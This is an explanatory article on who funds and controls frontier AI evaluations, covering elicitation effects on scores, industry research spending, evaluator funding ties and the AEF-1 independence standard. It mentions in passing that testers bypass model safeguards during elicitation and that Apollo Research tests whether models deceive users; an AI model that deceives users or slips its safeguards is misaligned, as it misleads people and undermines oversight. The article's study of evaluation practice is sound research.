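# Industry funding of AI evaluation: who pays to measure frontier models, and who decides what they can do

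## What is an AI evaluation, and who takes part in one?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can get it to do. The tester gives the model a set of tasks, records its answers or actions, and scores them against a rule. The tasks might be exam questions, bugs in real software, or a simulated computer network to break into. Most of the argument about these tests concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies train frontier models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These companies, called developers or labs, run most of the published tests on their own models, pay for much of the research on them, and decide which outsiders may try a model before its release.

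The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models from several companies. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of work, describes four methods. In automated tests, the model answers questions and software grades the answers. In agent tests, the model has tools and a longer task, such as finding a hidden string of text in a target computer. In red teaming, human experts try to get the model to give harmful help. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. Automated tests are cheap enough to cover many risks, but AISI warns against making strong claims based on them alone. It also thinks the science is too young for any outside evaluation to certify a model as safe.

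### Benchmarks and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare one model with another. GAIA, for example, has 466 tasks for a general-purpose assistant that has to browse the web and read files. An evaluation is the testing as a whole, including the choice of benchmark, the time allowed, the tools the model can use and the scoring. Some people use the terms differently. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks. It notes that others call that a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the testing as a whole.

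An audit is broader still, because it looks at the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An evaluation might show that a model can write working malware, while an auditor would check whether the company protects the model from theft and whether the safety team's objections reached the people who approved the release. Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that assess AI models, so they have a stake in there being more audits, but the distinction is still useful.

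People sometimes mistake evaluators for auditors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published the post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* because readers had taken it for an auditor. According to the post, METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or that it provided meaningful oversight. Some of its later work comes closer to an audit. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR drew on internal company documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

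### Why one model gets two scores

Elicitation is a tester's effort to draw out a model's best performance. AISI lists the usual techniques: rewording the prompt, adjusting the settings that control how the model generates text, training it further on similar tasks, bypassing its safeguards, and building a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and returns their results to it.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Someone wants to know how good a developer's new model is at hacking, and tests it on a benchmark of 100 tasks. The model always solves 20 of the tasks, never solves another 30, and solves each of the remaining 50 one time in five. With one attempt per task, it would solve 20 + 50 × 0.2 = 30 tasks on average.

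Another tester gives the same model a command line and standard hacking software, which raises its chance of solving each of the middle 50 tasks from one in five to one in two. The tester also allows five attempts at each task and counts it as solved if any attempt works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all five fail on one of these tasks is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The expected number of solved tasks is now 20 + 50 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 68.

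| Expected score out of 100 | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30 | 54 |
| Model with tools | 45 | 68 |

If the developer's policy calls for extra precautions above a score of 50, the same model is well below that threshold in one tester's results and well above it in the other's. Both scores can be correct. The lower one is roughly what a casual user gets from a single try. The higher one is closer to what a patient attacker gets, as long as the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked, which is usually easy in hacking.

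Gaps of this kind turn up in real tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) gave six models far more computing time than usual, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the limit from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added about 12 percentage points on average. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, raising it from 1 million to 10 million also added about 12 points. The spread was wide in both cases, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a much higher limit added almost nothing. More tokens therefore don't always raise the score, and a tester can't know in advance whether they will.

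The scaffold also affects a model's score. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models through three scaffolds on the same GAIA questions. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. That figure leaves out runs spoiled by a software defect; counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. One scaffold also had slightly different tools, which may account for part of the difference, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. For GPT-5.5, the gap was never more than about 6 points. Starace had predicted that the most capable models would be the least sensitive to the scaffold, but the results went against that.

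Elicitation can also inflate a model's score. If testers tune their prompts on the same questions they later report, the score partly measures the tuning. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and advises testers to tune on 70–80% of the questions and keep the rest unseen for the final run. Because elicitation can affect scores in these ways, *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, treats a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as a claim only about a test set-up.

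### Six decisions behind one score

Even for a test that looks simple, such as the hacking tasks the new model attempted, people have to make at least six decisions before the public sees a number. A different party can make each decision.

Someone has to choose which questions an evaluation will answer. "Can the model help a beginner break into a small firm?" and "Can it attack a power grid unaided?" require different tests, and a developer that asks only one of them will have no results on the other. AISI counts the freedom to choose which risks to test among the advantages of outside evaluators. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a British study that drew on interviews with 16 experts, found that policy proposals still let companies be selective about which evaluations they conduct.

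Then somebody designs the tasks. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager et al., 2025) describes four arrangements: a government does it, a government works with contractors, outsiders do it on grants, or the AI company does it. An outside tester may well use tasks that the developer wrote. Convenience also influences which tasks are chosen. In a hacking test, software can easily check whether a model found a hidden string, but it is much harder to check whether a real company's defenders would have noticed the break-in.

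Evaluators have to get the model from the developer, unless the developer has published its weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone can then run). Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can test the public version. Before release, the developer chooses who gets it, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. Results can also depend on which version evaluators receive. Anthropic gave AISI two successive snapshots of its Mythos Preview model, and according to McFadyen and colleagues, the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. Thorough elicitation is slow. AISI's lightest tier of testing takes a few days and its deepest can take several weeks, so a developer that hands over a model ten days before launch is in effect choosing the lighter testing.

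The budget for an evaluation run limits the elicitation. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 30 million tokens per attempt on one software benchmark, with ten attempts at each of 100 tasks. One model could therefore use up to 30 billion tokens, though many attempts ended early. Starace, an independent researcher, had planned to test every model with its reasoning mode on, but switched it off for all of them because the cost was unpredictable and the budget was limited. A developer testing its own model doesn't pay the same amount as an outside researcher.

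The next step is to interpret the score. Whether 68 out of 100 is alarming depends on how human hackers and earlier models scored on the same tasks, and on whether the tasks resemble anything a criminal would do. AISI says it aims to decide in advance which results would cross a threshold, so that nobody can move the threshold after seeing the score. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry ministry (ISED) asks evaluators to state why they built a test and which contexts the results apply to, so that readers can judge the interpretation for themselves.

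Finally, someone decides what to publish. There are good reasons to withhold some details, since a full account of a successful attack can help others carry out the next one. There are also commercial reasons, and an outsider who sees only the finished text can't easily tell which kind of reason applied. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that involves non-public information, usually through contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

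### Money, access and permission to publish

In a first-party evaluation, a developer tests its own model; in a third-party evaluation, another organisation tests it, whether or not the developer pays. Developers usually report their results in a system card, a document released with a model that describes its tests and safeguards. Most of the tests in system cards are the developer's own, but some are third-party. The developer largely decides how much a card reveals. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard that would require developers to explain what each test measured, how the testers ran it and how the result affected decisions.

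A "third-party" evaluation is one run by someone other than the developer. The developer may still have chosen the question, supplied the model, paid for the work and approved the text. It therefore helps to ask separately whether the evaluator depends on the developer for money, for access, and for permission to publish.

These often occur separately. AISI is a state body that doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it could test Mythos Preview only because Anthropic gave it access. A consultancy paid a flat fee by a developer depends on that developer for money, but its contract may let it publish whatever it finds. Starace needed no permission to publish and tested publicly available models, but the study still depended on the companies' services. A fault in one provider's interface was the main reason that half of the test conditions had incomplete data, and there was no way to ensure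 that Google's preview model would stay the same for anyone repeating the work.

Recent statements by developers and evaluators deal unevenly with money, access and publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says, as part of its test of independence, that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It also announced that METR would get employee-like access and publish its results, but it leaves access to Anthropic's discretion. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings (a flat fee would still be allowed), and be open about the access they had.

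Access is the hardest of the three to write a rule for, because an evaluator may want to be invited back, and that incentive exists even when no fee is paid. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the hope of future access can shape a current evaluation, and that the Forum's own standard for independent evaluation, AEF-1, cannot prevent this. The example in the post is an invented evaluator who fears that a harsh report will end the invitations, and the post doesn't show that any real evaluator has softened a report for this reason.

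### Who uses the results

Customers use evaluation results to choose between models, and according to Brundage and colleagues they typically rely on a mix of the developer's own tests and outsiders'. Investors want to know whether the product does what the company claims. Insurers have to price the harm a model might do, and some have excluded AI from their policies instead. Regulators also use evaluations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to document their risk analysis, including external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

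Among those who read a model's evaluation results, the developer usually has the most immediate power, because it decides whether to release the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, quotes Anthropic's policy at the time. If the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided to go ahead with a release, they would first send that decision to the board, along with the capability report behind it. It is harder to establish how often a bad result changes such a decision. Brundage and colleagues point to tests by the British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which developers then addressed before release. But the experts who spoke to the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2024 said that evaluations did not always lead to meaningful changes in what companies did or released.

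## Why do AI developers pay for so much of AI research?

Whether AI companies fund most AI research, as people often say, depends on what counts as funding. A company can spend money on its own researchers and computers, give grants to universities, or let outsiders use its models and computing for free. The claim almost certainly holds for in-house spending, but it doesn't hold for published academic papers, at least up to 2022. The figures needed to check it for free access are missing.

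### What companies spend on themselves

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to audited financial documents reported by Zitron (2026) in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. About $19 billion went on research and development, and almost $6 billion on sales, marketing and other expenses, according to *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. Revenue was only about $13 billion. OpenAI spent nearly three dollars for every dollar it took in, as Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Investors are therefore paying for a good deal of this research.

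Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing is less helpful. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that figure for the first half of 2026, but it can't all be counted as research spending because a developer also needs computing to serve its customers.

Public budgets are small by comparison. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the US federal government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research, about as much as Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory. The federal figure is from 2021 and excludes other governments' spending, but OpenAI alone spent more than twelve times as much on research and development in 2025. Public budgets would have had to grow enormously since 2021 to close that gap.

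However, the "research and development" in a company's accounts can include product engineering and training models for sale, as well as work that a university would recognise as research. The $19 billion figure therefore doesn't show how much OpenAI spent on finding out what its models can do, and a developer could spend more on research than any government while spending very little on evaluation.

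### Who pays for academic papers

Academics still write most AI papers. Stanford HAI's annual statistical survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, attributes 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 to academia, 12.4% to government institutions and 11.5% to industry, excluding papers with unknown author affiliations. But an author's employer doesn't always fund the research, and a professor's paper may be supported by a grant from Google.

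In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (December 2025), Gnewuch and Ruas tried to count directly the funders of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, mostly using data from 2018 to 2022. They took the funders' names from Scopus, a database that collects them mainly from papers' acknowledgements. One person reviewed the names that appeared more than ten times and marked as industry any funder that was neither public nor non-profit. Software then compared the rarer names with that list and accepted close matches.

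By this count, companies funded about 10% of the papers and public or non-profit bodies funded 51%. The rest named no funder. The industry share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

The true share is probably higher. Authors forget to thank funders, and a company's own staff may thank nobody because their employer pays their salaries, so their papers would be counted as unfunded. Scopus also lacked NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, so the researchers substituted a smaller one. Still, the data would have to miss a great many company-funded papers for companies to overtake public funders.

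According to the study's title, company-funded papers have higher citation impact, are more insular and show a stronger preference for recent work. The citation finding is the best supported, with a median of 86 citations for company-funded papers, 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with no funding.

Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers had high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding, but this gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. (A group has an h5-index of 570 if 570 of its papers from the past five years have at least 570 citations each.) This calculation favours smaller groups, and there were about five times as many papers with other funding as with company funding. If a group doubled in size by adding papers with the same citation counts as its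 existing ones, its h5-index would rise but wouldn't normally double, so its percentage would fall even though its papers were just as well cited.

Funding type also explains little of the variation in citations between individual papers. The study reports a correlation of 0.133 between the two and treats this as 13.3% of the variance. The usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives about 1.8%.

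The researchers measured insularity by taking the share of citations in company-funded papers that went to other company-funded papers, and subtracting the average share across all three funding groups. The difference was 2 percentage points. On the same measure, papers in the other two groups cited their own group even more disproportionately, so "greater insularity" is a puzzling description. Company-funded papers also cited slightly newer work, 4.79 years old on average, against 4.92 for papers with other funding and about five for unfunded papers. The gap of roughly seven weeks between the two funded groups might simply reflect the subjects that companies fund, since almost a third of their papers were about language processing, where new methods arrived quickly in those years.

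### Two older studies, and what has changed

Two earlier papers did much to establish the idea that industry dominates AI research. One of them, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. According to Gnewuch and Ruas's summary, 59% of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to Big Tech.

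That number is consistent with the 10% above because it is a much broader measure, counting any financial tie of any author, whether or not the money paid for the paper. If papers had five authors and each author independently had a one-in-six chance of such a tie, about 60% of papers would have at least one author with a tie. Neither percentage shows whether these ties bias what researchers find.

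*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) looked at computing power, data and people as well as papers. It found that the share of leading conference papers with an industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, and industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

The finding about models has held up. The AI Index attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry alone and one to academia alone. ("Notable" here means that the research group Epoch AI picked the model for reasons such as performance or historical importance, so this isn't a census.)

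Industry's role in published AI research seems to have started to decline. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025) examined 20,549 papers from two conferences between 2010 and 2023. The share that companies and universities wrote together rose from about 2017, peaked around 2020 or 2021, and then fell. According to the AI Index, industry accounted for 19 of the hundred most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, although the later list may change as citations build up.

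One explanation, which Gnewuch and Ruas suggest, is that companies are doing as much research as ever but publishing less of it at conferences. They point to major models that companies described only in reports they released themselves. Conference counts can't confirm this explanation, but it fits with the fact that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came out without their training code. If the explanation is right, anyone who wants to check a developer's claims is worse off than the older studies implied, because a company that dominates the journals at least has to show other researchers its methods.

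A count of "industry" papers can also be of little use for measuring grants from the developers of frontier models, because it depends on which companies are included. In Yamauchi and Katsurai's data, Microsoft's research lab in Asia took part in 612 joint papers, Alibaba in 544, and Google in 57. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among the top ten companies.

Figures for those grants are scarce. Anthropic (2026) has committed $10 million to Canadian AI research, which would be a large award for most university departments. Anthropic reportedly spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every five hours in the first half of 2026. Without a reliable total for all such grants, their share of university AI budgets is unknown, but nothing in the published counts suggests it is close to half.

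### Free models and computing

Developers also give researchers compute credits, meaning free or discounted use of models or computing time. This part of the claim has been neither proven nor disproven. Gnewuch and Ruas note that companies can support research with models, data, computing and expertise, and that their count of acknowledgements doesn't capture all of this support.

Even a full list of credits would be hard to add up. A researcher who gets $50,000 of credits receives something that would otherwise cost $50,000, but the developer gives up less than that, because its list price normally includes a margin and some of its machines might have been idle. A national total could use either the price to the researcher or the cost to the developer. The researcher's price seems better for judging dependence, since it is roughly what the group would have to find elsewhere if the developer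 withdrew its support.

### How the work moved into companies

The shift began with the cost of training. According to the AI Index, the world's computing capacity for AI has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, capacity grows about 36-fold in three years, while a university that doubled its computing budget every year would have only eight times as much. Companies can keep up because they expect to sell what they train, and investors will cover the losses in the meantime. They fund research as part of making those products.

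For a long time, academics who couldn't afford to train a large model could still afford to test one. An exam-style benchmark needs only one short answer per question. An agent test costs more because the model may take hundreds of steps and usually has to process much of its earlier work again at each one.

Suppose a university group wants to run one model on an agent benchmark of 100 software tasks, and each attempt at a task uses 2 million tokens, 95% of them for reading. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it charged $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. At those prices, reading costs 1.9 × $5 = $9.50 and writing costs 0.1 × $25 = $2.50, so each attempt costs $12.

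The group can save money through caching, where the provider stores text the model has already processed and charges a tenth of the normal price to read it again. If 90% of the reading comes from the cache, an attempt costs about $4.50, including the surcharge for storing text. The last row of the table uses the limits from McFadyen and colleagues' software benchmark.

| Test of one model on 100 tasks | Without caching | With caching |
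|---|---|---|
| One attempt, 2 million tokens | $1,200 | $450 |
| Five attempts, 2 million tokens each | $6,000 | $2,300 |
| Ten attempts, 30 million tokens each | $180,000 | $68,000 |

The split between reading and writing is an assumption, and the last row is an upper limit. The totals change in proportion to the model's prices. A group could pay for the cheapest version out of petty cash but would need a substantial grant for the most thorough one. Each total covers one model with one scaffold. Comparing five models across three scaffolds, as Starace did on GAIA, would bring the middle row to about $90,000 without caching, or $34,000 with it.

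Academics may not yet expect costs this high. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. One interviewee put the cost of computational work at less than a thousand dollars per paper. That is plausible for many papers, but it would barely cover the first row of the table. Research with human participants can cost far more. Another interviewee had planned a neuroscience study of people working with AI, at an estimated $300,000, but couldn't run it after losing a grant. Uplift studies, which are among the most direct ways to find out whether a model makes an attacker more dangerous, also require recruiting and supervising participants.

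A developer testing its own model pays only for machines and electricity. It can also approve a test in an afternoon, while an academic group may wait months for a funding decision. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, lack of time was the most serious barrier to research with human participants, and lack of money came second.

AI researchers have moved to the companies that have the computing power. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. An earlier study of researchers' careers, which Gnewuch and Ruas summarise, found that a quarter of AI researchers at five top institutions moved to companies. Pay is an obvious reason, especially when it includes shares that may multiply in value. But a researcher who wants to study the most capable models would have a reason to move even for the same salary, because the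 experiments are easier to do at a company. Each departure also removes someone who could have trained students or checked a company's results from outside, which reinforces the shift.

Developers also have data that no one else has. Their records of millions of conversations show what people ask a model to do, how often they try to get around its safeguards and where it fails them. A university can watch a few hundred volunteers for an hour, which is a poor way to measure how often something rare happens. Interviewees in the study by Bo and colleagues valued companies' access to large-scale data but doubted that companies use it neutrally. Two of them mentioned Facebook's 2014 experiment, which altered people's news feeds to test whether emotions spread between users. Only Facebook could have run the experiment at that scale, and the interviewees remembered it as an ethical failure. Most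 of the people surveyed were academics, and only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry, so company researchers might have answered differently.

### The benefits of company money

Company research has given the rest of the field a great deal. PyTorch, a software library created by Meta, is free and widely used in machine learning, including by academics who have never received a company grant. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) lists a 2024 study of hundreds of thousands of conference articles, which found that papers from industry teams were more likely to be highly cited and to be disruptive, meaning roughly that later authors cite them in place of the work they built on. This doesn't prove that corporate management improves science, because companies hire many of the best researchers and give them better equipment, but that may matter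 little to readers who benefit from the results.

A company's name on a paper also doesn't mean that the company ran the project. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that academics led most of the joint papers in their data, and that the content of those papers did not differ significantly from that of other papers. They compared the papers using automatic text classification, which could detect a difference in subject more easily than an omission that suited the company. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that company partners routinely steer academics toward a separate research agenda.

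It also seems fair for developers, rather than taxpayers or graduate students, to pay for testing, because developers create the risks and collect the revenue. And they can test a model while it is still in training, before outsiders can buy access, when a worrying result can still lead to a change in the model.

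## Who pays the outside evaluators, and are they independent?

Outside evaluators are supposed to catch what a developer misses or would rather not publish, and someone has to pay them. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tries to trace where the money comes from. The researchers matched every evaluation in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it, and those organisations to their funders.

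Developers ran 68% of the 519 mapped evaluations internally. Everyone else ran about 166, or roughly two per system card. The same outside organisations appear across developers, and some receive funding from developers they help to evaluate.

The 68% is a share of entries in documents, which may differ greatly from the share of effort. A multiple-choice test that software grades in an hour counts as one evaluation, and so does a month of red teaming. Because developers write the cards, the map also leaves out any test that a developer ran but didn't mention. It leaves out outside reports that appeared only on an evaluator's own website, too. Either omission could be large, and they bias the percentage in opposite directions.

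The paper also reports that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supplies much of the money, and that this concentration is significantly greater than chance would produce. As an invented example of such a comparison, suppose ten evaluators have three grants each, and each of the 30 grants is equally likely to have come from any of 20 funders. The average funder would have made 1.5 grants, and the chance that at least one funder made eight or more would be about 1 in 600. Chance would therefore be a poor explanation if one funder had made eight.

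But a large foundation with an AI programme will make more grants than a small one that mostly funds other work. Funders are not interchangeable, and most research fields would probably look concentrated by this standard.

Concentration among funders matters mainly because it can affect which questions evaluators study. If most outside evaluators depend on the same few donors, they may all study the risks that those donors worry about, even if no donor pressures them. The map covers only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* uses its results to argue for more disclosure and a wider range of funders.

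### Where the money comes from

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies. It is funded by donations from supporters including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. But it does use "significant free tokens" from developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

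It would be odd for METR to pay Anthropic to test Anthropic's model, so free tokens for testing are hard to object to. Free tokens for general research and engineering are closer to a donation, because METR would otherwise have to buy them or do less. METR's account of its funding doesn't put a dollar value on the free tokens, but the total may not be small, since one very thorough agent test could use up to $180,000 worth at the list prices in the previous section.

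METR has become stricter about donations from AI developers' staff. In an earlier fundraising post, it was open to donations from individual employees of AI labs, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. This probably reduces its funding, and METR said in the earlier post that fundraising limited its recruiting, since it competes for staff with the companies it evaluates.

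Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems and also evaluates them. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves, and as of November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations.

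An employee's gift doesn't give the employer a say in Transluce's work, and some of these donors may give because they worry about what their employer is building. Still, Transluce would lose almost a third of its revenue if Anthropic's staff stopped giving. The 38% may understate how much comes from people with a stake in these companies. Transluce counts donors as a developer's employees only if they worked there when they gave, so someone who left OpenAI a month earlier and kept their shares wouldn't count.

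Other evaluators sell their services. Epoch AI's *Our funding* page lists the research group's clients, though it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. OpenAI is listed three times, for the development of the FrontierMath benchmark, an audit of its data and a verifier for its open problems. Google DeepMind hired Epoch AI to evaluate models in 2025 and to test its "AI co-mathematician" in 2026. METR, which takes no money from developers, is also listed as the client for a software engineering benchmark.

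There is a reasonable case for paid contracts. The client covers the cost of the work, so the evaluator doesn't have to wait for a donor to fund it. An evaluator with several competing clients can also risk displeasing one of them. Epoch AI's other clients include investment firms and the European Union's AI Office. But the prospect of repeat business gives an evaluator a reason to keep a good customer happy. How serious this problem is depends on how much of Epoch AI's income each client provides, which a list of projects without amounts doesn't show.

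Evaluators also raise money from investors, who can include a competitor of the company being tested. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, raised money from Anthropic in April 2025, as Bak-Coleman points out. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four assessors for a pilot of embedded evaluation. This reverses the usual worry, because Anthropic might benefit if its rival looked bad. Irregular, a security company that tests models' hacking abilities, raised $80 million in 2025 in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Sequoia has also invested in OpenAI.

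Apollo Research, best known for testing whether models deceive their users, and METR are two of the four assessors in OpenAI's pilot. Both are among the four examples that Brundage and colleagues give of the small number of specialised private evaluators, along with SecureBio and Irregular. Brundage leads AVERI, an institute that OpenAI alumni founded to set standards for AI audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls OpenAI's partners credible but considers the pilot a retreat from what the company's chief executive had promised.

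Foundations may be less neutral than they appear, because some of their donors have invested in AI developers. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt as participants. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought METR money, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are the main funders of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has invited proposals for research on capability evaluations. Any of these investors may since have sold shares or given them away. But if a charity receives the shares, its grant budget still rises and falls with the company's value.

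Government money avoids that problem but creates another. METR earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, and Britain's AISI also supports it. The AI Office helps enforce the European Union's AI Act against companies that METR assesses, so a developer could reasonably question whether METR is entirely neutral between the Office and those companies. The Office, METR's client, is also helping to decide which evaluators qualify as independent. It has held a workshop on what should count as independence, which is the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

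Every funding route on this list involves some dependence, and some evaluators use several at once. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead.

### What evaluation reports disclose

Readers can allow for these ties only if they know about them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. It scored each report's coverage of a subject as 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive.

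| Subject of the disclosure | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Scope of the evaluation | 1.25 |
| Procedures | 1.15 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Identity of the evaluators | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection and payment of the evaluators | 0.15 |

The last score means that 17 of the 20 reports contained nothing about how the evaluators were selected or paid. The other three, all developers' papers about their own models, each scored 1. The seven reports by METR, Apollo and AISI all scored zero. Twelve reports gave details of the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background.

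Staufer and colleagues scored what each report included, not how well the tests were run, so a zero doesn't mean that there was a conflict of interest to hide. Some evaluators may also have described their funding elsewhere, such as on their websites, where a reader who knew to look could find it. But a regulator or journalist with only the report would have learned almost nothing about who paid for it.

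### What AEF-1 requires

The newest of those reports dates from February 2025. That December, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its standard for independent third-party evaluations, which includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. The Forum is a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Evaluators therefore wrote the rules for judging their own independence, as professions often do at first. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters of the standard.

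Under AEF-1, the developer of the system under test must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Most other ties only have to be disclosed. An evaluator must publish and follow a conflict of interest policy and clearly disclose any potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. The checklist covers whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor, among other ties. If a competitor owns shares in the evaluator, the evaluator must disclose that too.

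The field is small, and the people best able to test a frontier model have often worked at a company that builds one, or have friends who do. A rule against every tie might leave very few evaluators. Disclosure avoids that problem, but readers have to work out how much each tie matters. If they learn only that an evaluator once consulted for OpenAI, they can't tell whether to trust the report less, or by how much.

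The open letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published in September 2026 is stricter, though it applies only to evaluators who work inside a company. Under its terms, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, and the evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with them. Depending on what counts as significant, that could rule out an organisation with several developers as clients. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Even METR might not meet a strict reading of the operational requirement, since Anthropic supplies its access and some of its tokens.

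### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman published two posts about the Forum in late 2026. The first, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), describes a network in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, previously worked at OpenAI and at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds have supported METR. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce.

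These connections are real, but a diagram of them is hard to interpret without a comparison. Specialists in any small field tend to share employers and funders. The same diagram for nuclear engineers or vaccine researchers might look just as dense, and people would still disagree about whether that was a problem. Bak-Coleman says the argument is about structure, not anyone's intentions, and asks how readers would react if oil companies replaced the AI companies in the diagram.

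After that post, people involved with the Forum contacted Bak-Coleman and pointed to AEF-1 as their answer. The second post, from December 3, lists gaps in AEF-1.

**Past and future jobs.** The checklist's employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a competitor at the time of the evaluation. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which counts competing interests from the previous 48 months, and gives three examples of evaluators with past or prospective work for a developer. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company, and the checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the GPT-4o system card, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

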